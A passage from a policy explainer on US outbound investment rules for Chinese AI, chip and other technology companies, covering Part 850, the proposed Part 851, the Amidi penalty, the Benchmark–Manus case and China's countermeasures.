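Tips still have to be investigated, and large rewards attract bad tips as well as good ones. Informants abroad may break local secrecy laws or face retaliation that American law cannot prevent. Companies worry that staff will hand over trade secrets or go to the government before reporting a problem internally. Penalties could largely pay for the programme when the violator is a big manufacturer, but if a front company has already moved its money, there may be no penalty money to share with the informant.

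### Checking the Malaysian operator

Suppose the operator breaks the rules, either by sending 1,000 of its chips to China or by keeping them and renting them to the Singapore subsidiary without a licence.

| Method | 1,000 chips sent to China | 1,000 chips rented without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Random check of 30 serial numbers | 96 percent chance of detection | No |
| Electricity records | Weak clue | No |
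| Location verification | Missing or slow replies | No |
| Reports on customers | No | Yes, if the operator is honest or another record contradicts it |
| Informant | If an insider knows and talks | If an insider knows and talks |

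## Writing an outbound investment rule

When an American fund buys part of a Chinese company, most of the evidence is in the fund's own files, whereas an inspector can count the chips in a Malaysian data center. A government therefore relies on investors to judge their own deals, which they can do only if the rule's terms are clear before they sign. The drafter has to decide who must obey the rule, which transactions, foreign companies and technologies it covers, and which deals are banned and which only require notice.

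The United States has addressed these questions in two sets of rules. President Biden began the programme with Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. According to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings in foreign property to meet a foreign threat. The Treasury's regulations, 31 CFR Part 850, took effect on 2 January 2025 and are still in force. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much stricter replacement, Part 851, to carry out the COINS Act.

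The act makes the programme harder to undo, because a president could have revoked the executive order at any time but only Congress can repeal a statute. Newsroom America's *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) lists the five sectors Congress named: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems. The act also lets the Treasury Secretary add others after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments, and the Secretary has proposed adding biotechnology.

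### Who must obey

Part 850 applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. An American living in Berlin must follow it when she invests her savings in a friend's company in Shanghai.

To keep American companies from avoiding the rule by investing through foreign subsidiaries, Part 850 makes an American parent responsible for foreign entities it controls, usually by holding more than half of the votes. The parent has to report those entities' notifiable deals and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. The Treasury's first penalty involved such an entity. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not report the deal, according to Newsroom America's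 *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

Americans also hold senior jobs at foreign firms that no American controls. Suppose an American partner at a London fund decides which start-ups it backs. Part 850 forbids her to direct a deal that would be illegal for an American fund, so she has to leave that decision to her colleagues. If an American fund would only have to notify the Treasury of the deal, she doesn't have to do anything. The proposal would require her to notify the Treasury herself of any such deal she "knowingly" directs, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

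The new duty would give the Treasury information about foreign funds that it could not otherwise demand. It would also put the partner in an awkward position, because she would have to report her employer's confidential business to the US government. A London fund may keep Americans out of such decisions, or avoid hiring them.

### Which transactions count

An American who owns a tenth of a Chinese company has much more reason to help it recruit engineers than one who lends it money at ordinary interest. The executive order was partly about this kind of help, which the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) calls the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment.

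Part 850 accordingly concentrates on deals that give the investor a stake in the company's success. It covers:

- purchases of shares, and of rights that can turn into shares
- loans that give the lender something like an owner's rights, such as a board seat or a share of profits
- joint ventures
- new operations in China that will do restricted work
- stakes in foreign funds that the investor knows are likely to invest in Chinese companies in the restricted sectors, if the funds then do so

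The last item prevents an American pension fund from using a fund in Hong Kong to make investments it could not make directly. But an investor with a small stake in a large fund has little say over where the money goes. Part 850 exempts limited partners, the passive investors in such funds, if they commit no more than $2 million or get a binding promise about how the fund will use their money. A promise to avoid prohibited deals exempts them only from the ban, so the promise must also cover notifiable deals to exempt them from the duty to notify.

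Part 850 also exempts publicly traded securities. Someone who buys 100 Alibaba shares on the New York Stock Exchange gives Alibaba no advice and usually no money, because the payment goes to another shareholder. The exemption does not cover a buyer who gets rights, such as appointing a director, that go beyond the usual protections of a minority shareholder. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* mentions further guidance that the Treasury issued in December 2025 because investors still found the exemption's limits unclear.

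The proposal would keep an exclusion for stock purchases and add one for small deals, whereas Part 850 has no general minimum. ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the rule "would only apply to investments that exceed $50,000". If that description is right, small deals would be exempt from the bans as well as the notice requirements, so an American could invest $40,000 in a Chinese AI start-up even if a larger investment in it would be banned.

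A drafter who adds such a minimum should require investors to add up related purchases. Otherwise an investor could avoid the rule by buying a $90,000 stake in two halves. A low minimum makes sense only if small investors bring little besides money. A famous engineer who invests $40,000 and spends a day a week at the company may help it more than a bank that invests $4 million.

### Which foreign companies

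Part 850 covers companies that do restricted work and have a strong enough connection to China, Hong Kong or Macau. The connection is strong enough if the company has its headquarters or principal place of business there, or is organised under local law. It is also strong enough if Chinese persons together hold at least half of the company's shares, voting rights or board votes.

Another test covers parent companies that are not Chinese but whose business is mostly Chinese. Baker McKenzie's *US Treasury Department Issues Proposed Rules Restricting US Outbound Investment* describes the version that the Treasury proposed in 2024. An investor has to check whether more than 50 percent of the parent's revenue, or of certain other financial measures, comes from a covered Chinese company. If a Japanese group gets 60 percent of its revenue from a subsidiary in Shanghai that designs chips, an American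 who buys new shares in the Japanese parent is treated much like someone investing in the subsidiary.

Start-ups can avoid some of these tests by moving their managers abroad. Part 850 defines a company's principal place of business as the place where its managers direct it, so a founder can move to Singapore with a few executives and leave the main business in Shenzhen. The Treasury struggled to justify its review of an American investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had done something similar. According to Rhodium Group, the place where a company carries on its main business would also count under the proposal, wherever its formal headquarters are.

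The proposal would also cover companies under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person. For example, if a Chinese founder owns 30 percent of a Singapore company and foreign funds own the rest, the ownership test does not cover the company, but the new control test would if a contract lets the founder run it.

This closes a gap, but control is harder to check than ownership because a side agreement between founders, unlike a shareholding, may not appear in any record. The test also covers individual Chinese citizens and permanent residents. Read literally, it could cover a Toronto company with no business in China because the founder who runs it still has a Chinese passport. The drafter could avoid this by exempting founders who have settled permanently in an allied country, but some might obtain residence there just to qualify.

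The COINS Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered. American sanctions already prevent most investment in several of them, so China will probably remain the programme's main focus. The act covers Venezuela only while it "remains under the Maduro regime", according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). This condition means Congress doesn't have to pass another law when the government changes, but someone still has to decide whether the old regime has gone.

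### How to define AI

An investment rule for AI could cover every company that uses the technology, only those that build it, or only those that build its most capable or dangerous forms. Part 850 takes the last approach, sorting companies by the purpose of their AI systems and the number of operations used to train them. The proposal would replace these criteria with a ban on investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, or "SI system" in the Treasury's new terminology.

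| The AI system a Chinese company develops | Part 850 | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| Solely for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for such use by the company | Ban | Ban |
| Designed for such use among others, without that intention | Notice | Ban |
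| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notice | Ban |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notice | Ban |
| Anything else | Neither | Ban |

The biological threshold is lower because models trained on DNA or protein sequences are generally much smaller than language models but might still help someone design a pathogen.

The 1,000 H200s rented by the Singapore subsidiary in the Malaysian transaction perform about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. If the subsidiary's Chinese parent used all of those operations to train one commercial language model, a California fund could then buy shares in the parent but would have to notify the Treasury under Part 850. After about 146 days of training, the model would pass 10²⁵ operations and the same purchase would be illegal.

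The Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to distinguish advanced models, according to Rhodium Group. DeepSeek's V3 supports this explanation. The company's figures of 2.79 million chip-hours at about 17 percent of the H800's maximum speed imply:

2.79 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.17 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computing needed to trigger the ban, yet the model rivalled the leading American models of its time. Under the compute test alone, an American fund could have invested in DeepSeek as long as it reported the investment. As training methods improve, better models will fall below a threshold fixed in 2024 every year.

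Investors also have difficulty checking how much compute a start-up has used. The start-up may not know how many operations it used, or may prefer not to say. It can also download an open model and adapt it with little compute, in which case the amount it used is a poor guide to what the product can do. BIS can measure a chip more easily because it can test the hardware.

The purpose-based tests had a different weakness, because Part 850 did not define "control of robotic systems". A model that moves a robot's arm clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether one that only tells the robot which parcel to pick up does too. Rhodium Group explains that the proposal would cover anything that runs on a model, including software agents, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. Investors would no longer have to decide whether a model controls a robot.

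A rule that simple would also be a very broad ban. It would cover a company in Chengdu that trains a small model to spot diseased tomatoes and a Chinese online shop that trains its own model to recommend shoes, because both develop AI systems. A month later, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from its remote-access rule. If both texts stand, the shop will be able to rent thousands of American chips for its recommender system but not take $100,000 from an American venture fund.

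The word "develop" limits the ban somewhat. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes a ban on investing in companies that develop such systems, so a restaurant chain that merely buys a chatbot should fall outside it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a company that buys a model and adapts it to its own data, as many companies now do. A final rule that defined how much adaptation counts as development would save investors much of the trouble that the thresholds caused.

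The Treasury had less drastic options. It could have kept the thresholds and lowered them every year, which would have accounted for progress but not made checking easier. It could also have banned investment in AI generally and exempted a few uses, such as farming and retail. These exemptions would spare the tomato company, but a company can change its product after the investment. A model that steers a delivery drone could become a weapon this way, though one that sorts vegetables is unlikely to.

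### Other technologies and lists

For semiconductors, the Treasury still distinguishes between technologies. The proposal would ban investment in companies that make high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips and certain optical parts for AI data centers, according to Rhodium Group. It would require notice for investments in companies that develop or make other chips. The Treasury can make this distinction because engineers can describe a chip or a machine precisely, and because only some chips and machines are hard for China to obtain elsewhere.

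The proposed ban is broader for biotechnology. WilmerHale reports that it covers companies that use biological systems to make drugs, vaccines, biofuels or explosives, and companies that develop brain-computer interfaces. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start by requiring notice, to learn which investments were risky, and to ban at most a few military niches. Few of the proposed categories have technical limits, so a Chinese company making an ordinary vaccine could fall under the same ban as one making a toxin.

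A rule can also use lists of companies to determine which deals need notice and which are banned. Under Part 850, a deal that would normally need only a notice is illegal if the Chinese company is on the Entity List or certain other government lists. The proposal would add the Pentagon's 1260H list and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies. For example, an American fund could invest in a Chinese company that packages ordinary chips and notify the Treasury, unless the company or one of its affiliates was on the 1260H list.

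Lists make clear which companies investors can't invest in, and they let the government treat a dangerous company differently from a harmless one that makes the same product. But extending the ban to affiliates means investors also have to identify the target's sister companies, which is harder than searching for one name. The lists would matter mainly for chips, because AI developers would be off limits whether or not they were listed.

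### What the Treasury learns from notices

Under Part 850, an investor has up to 30 days after completing a notifiable deal to report it. The investor does not need the Treasury's approval, and the Treasury normally learns of the deal after the money has moved. Officials can use the notices to see where American capital is going and to decide what to ban next.

In the programme's first 21 months, the U.S. Treasury received about 100 notices, fewer than five a month, from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. The number could be low because investors avoided Chinese AI and chip companies, structured deals to fall outside the rule, or did not report them. The Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that may have been prohibited or that nobody reported. Many investors evidently found the rule hard to apply, since the Treasury also published answers to more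 than 50 frequently asked questions.

A ban on all investment in Chinese AI developers would end most of the notices investors file about AI deals. Officials would know less about who was trying to finance these companies and whether the ban was stopping investments that mattered. The Treasury could still collect some of this information by asking investors to report deals they abandoned because of the ban, though investors would have little reason to answer fully.

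A ban has the practical advantage of stopping an investment before the investor can help the start-up. If officials only receive a notice after 30 days, the investor may already have made introductions or brought the start-up its first American customers, and officials cannot undo that help.

### A stake in a robotics start-up

Suppose a California venture fund wants to pay $5 million for 10 percent of a start-up in Shenzhen that makes robot arms for warehouses. The start-up used 10²¹ operations to train the model that moves the arms. It has no military customers and is not on any list.

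Under Part 850, the fund is a US person, its purchase of shares is a covered transaction, and the start-up is based in China. The start-up trained its model with only a hundredth of the computing power that would by itself require notice. But it intends the model to control robots, so the fund must still notify the Treasury. The fund can complete the purchase and take a board seat before filing, as long as it files within 30 days of completion.

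Under the proposal, the fund would not need to ask about computing or purpose. The start-up develops an AI system, so the fund could not buy the shares. Small changes to the deal affect the two versions differently:

| Change to the deal | Part 850 | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Notice | Ban |
| The start-up makes software that reads parcel labels, not robots | Neither | Ban |
| The start-up intends the arms' AI for loading army missiles | Ban | Ban |
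| The start-up is a Singapore business whose Chinese founder owns 30 percent and controls it by contract | Neither | Ban |
| The fund invests $40,000 | Notice | Neither |
| The start-up is listed in Hong Kong and the fund buys ordinary shares on the exchange | Neither | Neither |
| A London fund makes the investment and its American partner directs it | Neither | The partner must step aside |

The proposal would tighten the result in most rows but relax it for the $40,000 stake. Amidi's $92,478 investment in Noematrix would have been too large for the small-deal exception. Because Noematrix develops AI, Amidi would have had to take all reasonable steps to prevent the investment instead of reporting it.

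### Penalties and timetable

The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000, more than twice the amount invested, for not reporting the investment. It issued the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). Violations of Part 850 carry the same penalties as violations of US economic sanctions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations*. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was about $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Twice Amidi's investment was $184,956, so the fixed amount was the limit.

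A fixed amount like this matters for small investments, because without it an investor who hid a $10,000 stake would risk only $20,000 and might take the chance. The Treasury can also order the investor to sell if the deal was illegal. A sale ends the relationship, but the company keeps the money and whatever it has learned.

Newsroom America reports that the Treasury found Amidi's investment through its own monitoring. The Treasury may soon have more money for such work. The COINS Act authorises $150 million a year for two years, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025). By comparison, the committee that screens foreign investments in American businesses had about $45 million in 2025. Congress still has to appropriate the new money, but the amount suggests that lawmakers expect the Treasury to look for unreported deals as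 well as read the notices it receives.

The Treasury is taking comments on Part 851 until 7 December 2026. The act gave it 450 days from enactment to issue regulations, as McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* explains, so the final rule is due by 13 March 2027. Officials will have about three months to read the comments and decide what to change. Part 850 applies in the meantime, and under the proposal it would continue to govern deals made during that period. The California fund could still buy its stake in the robotics start-up today and report it. But if it plans to invest another $5 million next summer, that purchase may be illegal by then.

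## Arguments for and against restricting outbound investment

The California fund's $5 million would make little difference to the Chinese AI industry, which raises more than $10 billion a year from investors. The case for blocking the purchase depends mainly on what the fund would give the robotics start-up besides money, and on how easily the start-up could get that elsewhere.

### What investors bring besides money

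Supporters of the restrictions worry less about an investor's money than about the advice, contacts and reputation that come with it. Freshfields' *U.S. Outbound Investment Restrictions on the Horizon* (2024) says President Biden's order targets investments that bring reputation and managerial expertise to Chinese technology.

Export controls don't cover most of the help that investors give companies. They cover technical information such as chip designs, but an investor who explains how to price a product or recommends engineers isn't exporting anything on a control list. Supporters of investment restrictions also think it's inconsistent to deny a company American chips while American investors fund the substitutes. ABC News quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, as saying that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely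 as technology transfer can".

In late 2026, US policy is inconsistent in the opposite direction. BIS has approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, while the Treasury proposes to ban investment in any Chinese company that develops AI. Officials could argue that selling chips to a company takes money from it, while buying its shares gives it money. But DeepSeek's founder has said money was never his company's problem, and chips are much harder to replace, so a government that could restrict only one should probably restrict chips.

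### How much American money reached Chinese AI

The most detailed count of American investors in Chinese AI companies was published in 2023 and covers 2015 to 2021, before the US programme existed. Researchers searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, and found 167 American investors, who had backed 251 companies.

| | All deals | Deals with an American investor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
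| Number | 2,299 | 401 | 17 percent |
| Value | $110 billion | $40.2 billion | 37 percent |

The 37 percent overstates the American contribution, because it includes everything that Chinese and other investors put into the same deals. The researchers could not tell how much each investor had paid. If Americans supplied a quarter of the money in their deals, their share of the total was about 9 percent:

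40.2 × 0.25 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.09

On these figures, deals with an American investor averaged about $100 million and deals without one averaged about $37 million. Supporters of restrictions can argue that American backers help companies raise more, though the Americans may instead have picked companies that everybody wanted to fund. The timing of the American deals is better evidence for the supporters, since 91 percent came at venture capital stages, when a company has most to gain from advice and introductions.

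Much of this investment had stopped before the US rule took effect in January 2025. American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook data reported by Reuters in August 2023. Sequoia Capital, a major American venture firm, announced in 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm, now called HSG.

*DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) cites more recent PitchBook figures, which cover investors of all nationalities. Chinese AI companies raised $23.3 billion in 2021 and have raised about $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025.

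Nobody appears to have published a study of what the US rule itself changed. Total funding held steady after January 2025, so the rule did not visibly shrink the industry. The funding total is weak evidence, though, because state funds may have replaced American money, and a few very large deals can hide the loss of many small ones. The median AI deal grew from $4 million in 2020 to $7.4 million in 2026.

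A better study would compare start-ups that had American backers before 2025 with similar start-ups that did not. It would need to track their hiring and foreign customers as well as their funding, because the rule is meant to cut off the help that American backers give more than their money.

### Can Chinese companies do without Americans?

Opponents of the restrictions argue that Chinese AI companies can replace American investment with domestic money. Their best example is DeepSeek, which seems able to raise so much at home that it hardly needs $5 million from a Californian fund. It had refused outside money for years, but by May 2026 it was reportedly raising up to $7.35 billion, about 70 percent of what all Chinese AI companies raised in a typical recent year. The lead investor was the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that also finances China's largest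 chipmakers.

Supporters reply that a state fund can't offer the same help. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, summarizes a 2024 study that provides some evidence on this. Compared with private investors, Chinese government venture funds tended to choose companies that had produced less software, and those companies then grew faster. Among AI companies with both government and private venture funding, 71 percent got the government's money first, which encouraged private investors to follow.

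The Chinese state can therefore give a start-up credibility as well as money, at least among Chinese investors. It is less able to introduce the start-up to American customers or to engineers in the United States who have built similar products. Supporters' argument is stronger for young companies that want to sell abroad than for DeepSeek, which was famous before it took outside money.

Opponents also argue that the rule achieves little because most American investors had already left the Chinese AI market. If so, it also does little harm, and it may stop them from returning when Chinese AI looks profitable again. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 revived interest in Chinese start-ups, and within a few months an American firm had invested in one of the most promising.

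### What Americans lose

American investors give up the profits from companies they are barred from backing. The size of the loss depends on where they invest the money instead. A fund that can invest in American AI start-ups loses only the difference in returns, but a fund that built its business on expertise in China may have no good alternative.

Investors also learn about the companies they fund. A board member sees a Chinese company's product plans, costs and difficulties long before the public does. Opponents of restrictions worry that the United States will understand Chinese AI less well without American investors on company boards. But board members generally have to keep company business confidential, so little of what they know reaches the US government. Officials can learn about investments from the notices investors file, and about technology from the models and papers that Chinese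 companies publish.

Unclear definitions can stop deals that the government does not want to prevent. Suppose a fund has to spend $100,000 on lawyers to find out whether the rules cover a company. That adds 0.2 percent to the cost of a $50 million stake but 10 percent to the cost of a $1 million stake, so small investors will give up first. The Treasury could reduce the problem by answering questions about particular deals in advance, provided it answered before the company found another investor.

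A broad ban removes some doubts, but it also forbids more deals that are harmless and encourages Chinese retaliation. China's commerce ministry urged Washington on 24 October to drop the proposed rule, called it discriminatory and reserved the right to take countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews' *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026).

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that investors from other countries can replace the Americans. If a fund in Paris buys the tenth of the robotics start-up that the California fund had to pass up, the start-up gets the same $5 million, and the French investors get the profit. They may have fewer contacts in Silicon Valley, but they can hire people who have them. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury already has a similar concern about biotechnology, where European drug companies could use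 Chinese research that American competitors could not.

The United States can respond by persuading other governments to adopt similar rules. Rhodium Group expects it to push for them in trade deals, and the European Union has begun to review its own investors' outbound investments. Until other governments restrict investment too, the American rule mainly denies Chinese companies American contacts, while most of the world's money remains available to them.

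### Benchmark and Manus

The best-documented test of these arguments is Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website on its own. A demonstration video made Manus famous in March 2025, and soon after, Benchmark, an early backer of eBay and Uber, led a $75 million investment in the company.

The Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the outbound investment rule covered the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Benchmark had not notified the Treasury, because several American law firms had advised that it didn't need to. They gave two reasons:

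- Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds products on other companies' models. It used models from Anthropic and Alibaba, and adapted some of them, but trained none from scratch.
- Manus was not really Chinese. Its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in four countries, and it stored its data outside China with Western cloud companies.

The second reason was weaker than it sounds, because where a company's managers work and who owns it also count under Part 850. The first was harder for the Treasury to dismiss, since the rule was unclear about how much adaptation counted as developing AI. But it was a poor guide to how much Manus mattered, because a company can advance AI by finding better ways to use existing models. Manus's chief scientist had also published his own models in an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning model.

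The Treasury has announced no penalty against Benchmark, but the firm has been criticized in Silicon Valley. Semafor quotes Delian Asparouhov, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, who wrote that Benchmark's partners were "def assets to China".

When senators asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about the investment in Manus at a hearing, he argued instead that the United States should bring the world's best people to the country, where they would find investors. For a time Manus seemed to be heading in roughly that direction. It moved its headquarters to Singapore later in 2025, and in late December the American company Meta completed its purchase of Manus for about $2 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026).

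The deal also shows the gains investors can miss by staying out. Manus was reportedly valued at about $500 million when Benchmark invested. If Benchmark's $75 million bought 15 percent of the company, that stake was worth $300 million at Meta's price about eight months later, four times the original investment.

Beijing objected to the sale, and on 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that officials summoned Manus's two founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. Meta maintained that the deal was lawful.

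On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to undo it. The commission announced this in a one-line statement (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). According to the law firm O'Melveny, it was the first time China had ordered the reversal of a completed deal under its rules for reviewing foreign investment.

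The original shareholders then bought the company back from Meta. In July, they planned to pay the same $2 billion, with Tencent as the largest shareholder but without a controlling stake, according to Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (2026). HSG and the Chinese venture firm ZhenFund were also to take part. Benchmark chose not to, according to DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus*. By 12 August the buyback was complete and Manus was independent again, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026).

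Opponents of investment controls can argue that American money in this case helped draw a talented Chinese team abroad and into an American company. Supporters can respond that the American-backed product later passed to owners led by Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The proposed US rule would probably have stopped Benchmark's investment in Manus, because it covers agent software and companies that do most of their business in China. It would still be unclear, though, what counts as developing AI. Without Benchmark, Manus might well have raised the money in China and stayed there.

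### China's own restrictions

The United States uses its restrictions to keep American money and expertise from helping Chinese companies, while China uses its own to stop companies, engineers and technology from leaving the country.

Beijing has also tried to control who funds its AI companies. In April 2026 officials told several private firms, including the AI developer Moonshot, to refuse American capital unless the government had approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Lazarus also names the developers StepFun and ByteDance.

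The NDRC denied this in May, when its spokesperson said that China had "never required" technology companies to refuse foreign investment (The Standard, *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*). The denial doesn't quite contradict the reports, since officials may require companies to get approval for foreign investment without telling them to refuse it, and may give such guidance orally.

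A formal regulation on outbound investment followed on 1 July. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains its main provisions:

- It covers individuals living in China as well as companies. A founder who is a foreign citizen may also fall under it if the business needs her to spend time there.
- The government can review foreign investments that may affect national security, and can order investors to sell even after a deal is complete.
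- Investors may not use a foreign investment to export controlled technology without permission. This includes indirect methods, such as moving engineers abroad, training foreign staff or giving technical guidance from China.
- The government can retaliate against foreign organisations that discriminate against Chinese investors or break off normal business with them.

Suppose the founder of the Shenzhen robotics start-up wants to attract American investment by moving to Singapore with five engineers. If the robot software is on China's list of restricted technology, she needs a licence before the engineers move, even if they take only their knowledge and nobody sends a file. Beijing could later order her to sell the Singapore company. The law firm Pillsbury notes that violators can also face fines and limits on future investment abroad.

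The rule on retaliation can leave companies unable to satisfy both governments. If a Singapore start-up forces out its Chinese shareholder so that American funds can invest, it may meet US requirements but break Chinese law. Much depends on regulations that China has yet to issue, including those that set the procedure and thresholds for security reviews.

Besides investment rules, The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* reports wider travel restrictions on leading AI researchers at private companies and pressure on AI firms to organise themselves under mainland Chinese law.

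All this makes the American restrictions less important for companies like Moonshot, which may now have to turn away American funds anyway. It also suggests that Beijing thinks its leading AI companies can manage without American money, which supports the opponents' first argument. But Beijing protested against the wider US rule in October. It may want American money for other companies, or it may prefer to decide which companies get it.

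### Notice, sector bans or sanctions

A government can require investors to report deals, ban deals in whole sectors, or impose sanctions on particular companies. Each approach has its own strengths, and the Treasury has combined them.

| | Notice only | Ban by sector | Sanctions on named companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the investor must find out | What the company does | What the company does | Whether the company is on a list, and sometimes who owns it |
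| New start-up that nobody in government knows | Officials learn of it | Investor may not fund it | Investor may fund it |
| Harmless company in a covered sector | Investor reports the deal | Investor may not fund it | Investor may fund it |
| Foreign investors | Can invest | Can invest | May stay away if the sanctions are severe |

Requiring investors to notify the government of their deals wouldn't block any investments, but it is the cheapest option and the best way to find out whether bans are necessary. The Crunchbase study recommended a pilot programme to collect data because the government could not then monitor these investments effectively.

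Sanctions on specific companies are clearer for investors, but officials must first identify the right companies. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gave the example of 7Invensun, a Chinese eye-tracking company in which the American chipmaker Qualcomm invested in 2016. CSET knew of no contract between 7Invensun and the Chinese army, but found that it had published AI research with known military companies. Officials would have to notice those papers and decide whether they justified sanctions. If 300 Chinese AI companies needed this kind of review and officials could complete 50 a year, reviewing them all would take six years, and new companies would appear in the meantime.

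A major advantage of severe sanctions over sector bans is that they frighten investors of every nationality, because they can freeze a company's assets and cut it off from payments in dollars. Milder sanctions keep only Americans away. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, the face-recognition company, days before it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale but completed it within three weeks with help from Chinese state-backed investors, raising about $740 million, close to what it had originally sought.

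Congress argued for more than two years over whether to regulate outbound investment by sector or by company. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a notice requirement for investments in certain sectors to the annual defence bill. Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, opposed sector-based rules and preferred sanctions on particular companies. The final bill left the requirement out.

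Supporters of sector rules included the two senior members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Michael McCaul and Gregory Meeks, who introduced a bill with both bans and notification requirements. They wanted to cover companies before officials had identified each one as a danger. McHenry's side wanted to avoid a new bureaucracy and give investors a list they could check. Sanctioning listed companies also had more effect on foreign investors, at least if the sanctions were severe.

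In December 2024 congressional leaders put a compromise into a spending bill, but dropped it when Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the bill as a whole. A year later Congress passed the COINS Act, which gave each side part of what it wanted. The act put the sector-based programme into law and also lets the president sanction particular companies that do significant defence or surveillance work.

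## Acting alone or with allies

A government that wants to keep technology or investment from a rival has to decide what to do about suppliers and investors in other countries. A fund in Paris can buy a 10% stake in a Chinese start-up if American funds are barred from doing so, and a Japanese company might have a machine similar to one that American companies may not sell to a Chinese chip factory. The government can restrict only its own companies and hope that foreign ones don't replace them, apply its own law to foreign companies, or ask their governments to adopt similar rules. The United States has tried all three approaches since 2022, sometimes for the same machine.

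### When one supplier withdraws

Suppose Chinese factories buy 100 etching machines a year, 60 from American companies and 40 from Japanese ones, and Washington bans the American sales. China's loss depends on how many extra machines the Japanese companies supply, which officials call backfill:

| Extra Japanese machines a year | Machines China gets | China's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 percent |
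| 20 | 60 | 40 percent |
| 40 | 80 | 20 percent |
| 60 | 100 | None |

The Japanese companies may not even have to build more machines. They can send China 60 that they would have sold in South Korea and Taiwan, and the American companies can sell their 60 spare machines to those customers instead. Every customer then has as many machines as before. This exchange is slow in practice because a chipmaker has to readjust its production process before it can use another company's machine.

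If the Japanese companies have to expand and can raise their annual output by 15 machines each year, China is short 45 machines in the first year, 30 in the second and 15 in the third, or 90 in all. The shortfall ends in the fourth year, but the American companies still lose 60 sales a year. If Japan joins the ban after the first year, China gets no machines from the second year on unless it makes its own.

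A market share of 60 percent is also an average across types of machine. American companies might make all of one type and few of another, and a factory that lacks one essential type can't produce advanced chips. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* says the October 2022 rule identified 11 types of advanced equipment with no foreign substitute. The United States could act alone on those, at least for a time.

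The United States could not act alone for long. An analysis on the legal website JD Supra estimated that the US controls could have affected the Chinese chip industry for a decade, but that the industry might have recovered within a couple of years with Dutch and Japanese help. Both figures are guesses, but the gap between them shows why the United States needed the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan.

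### How US rules reach a factory in Taiwan

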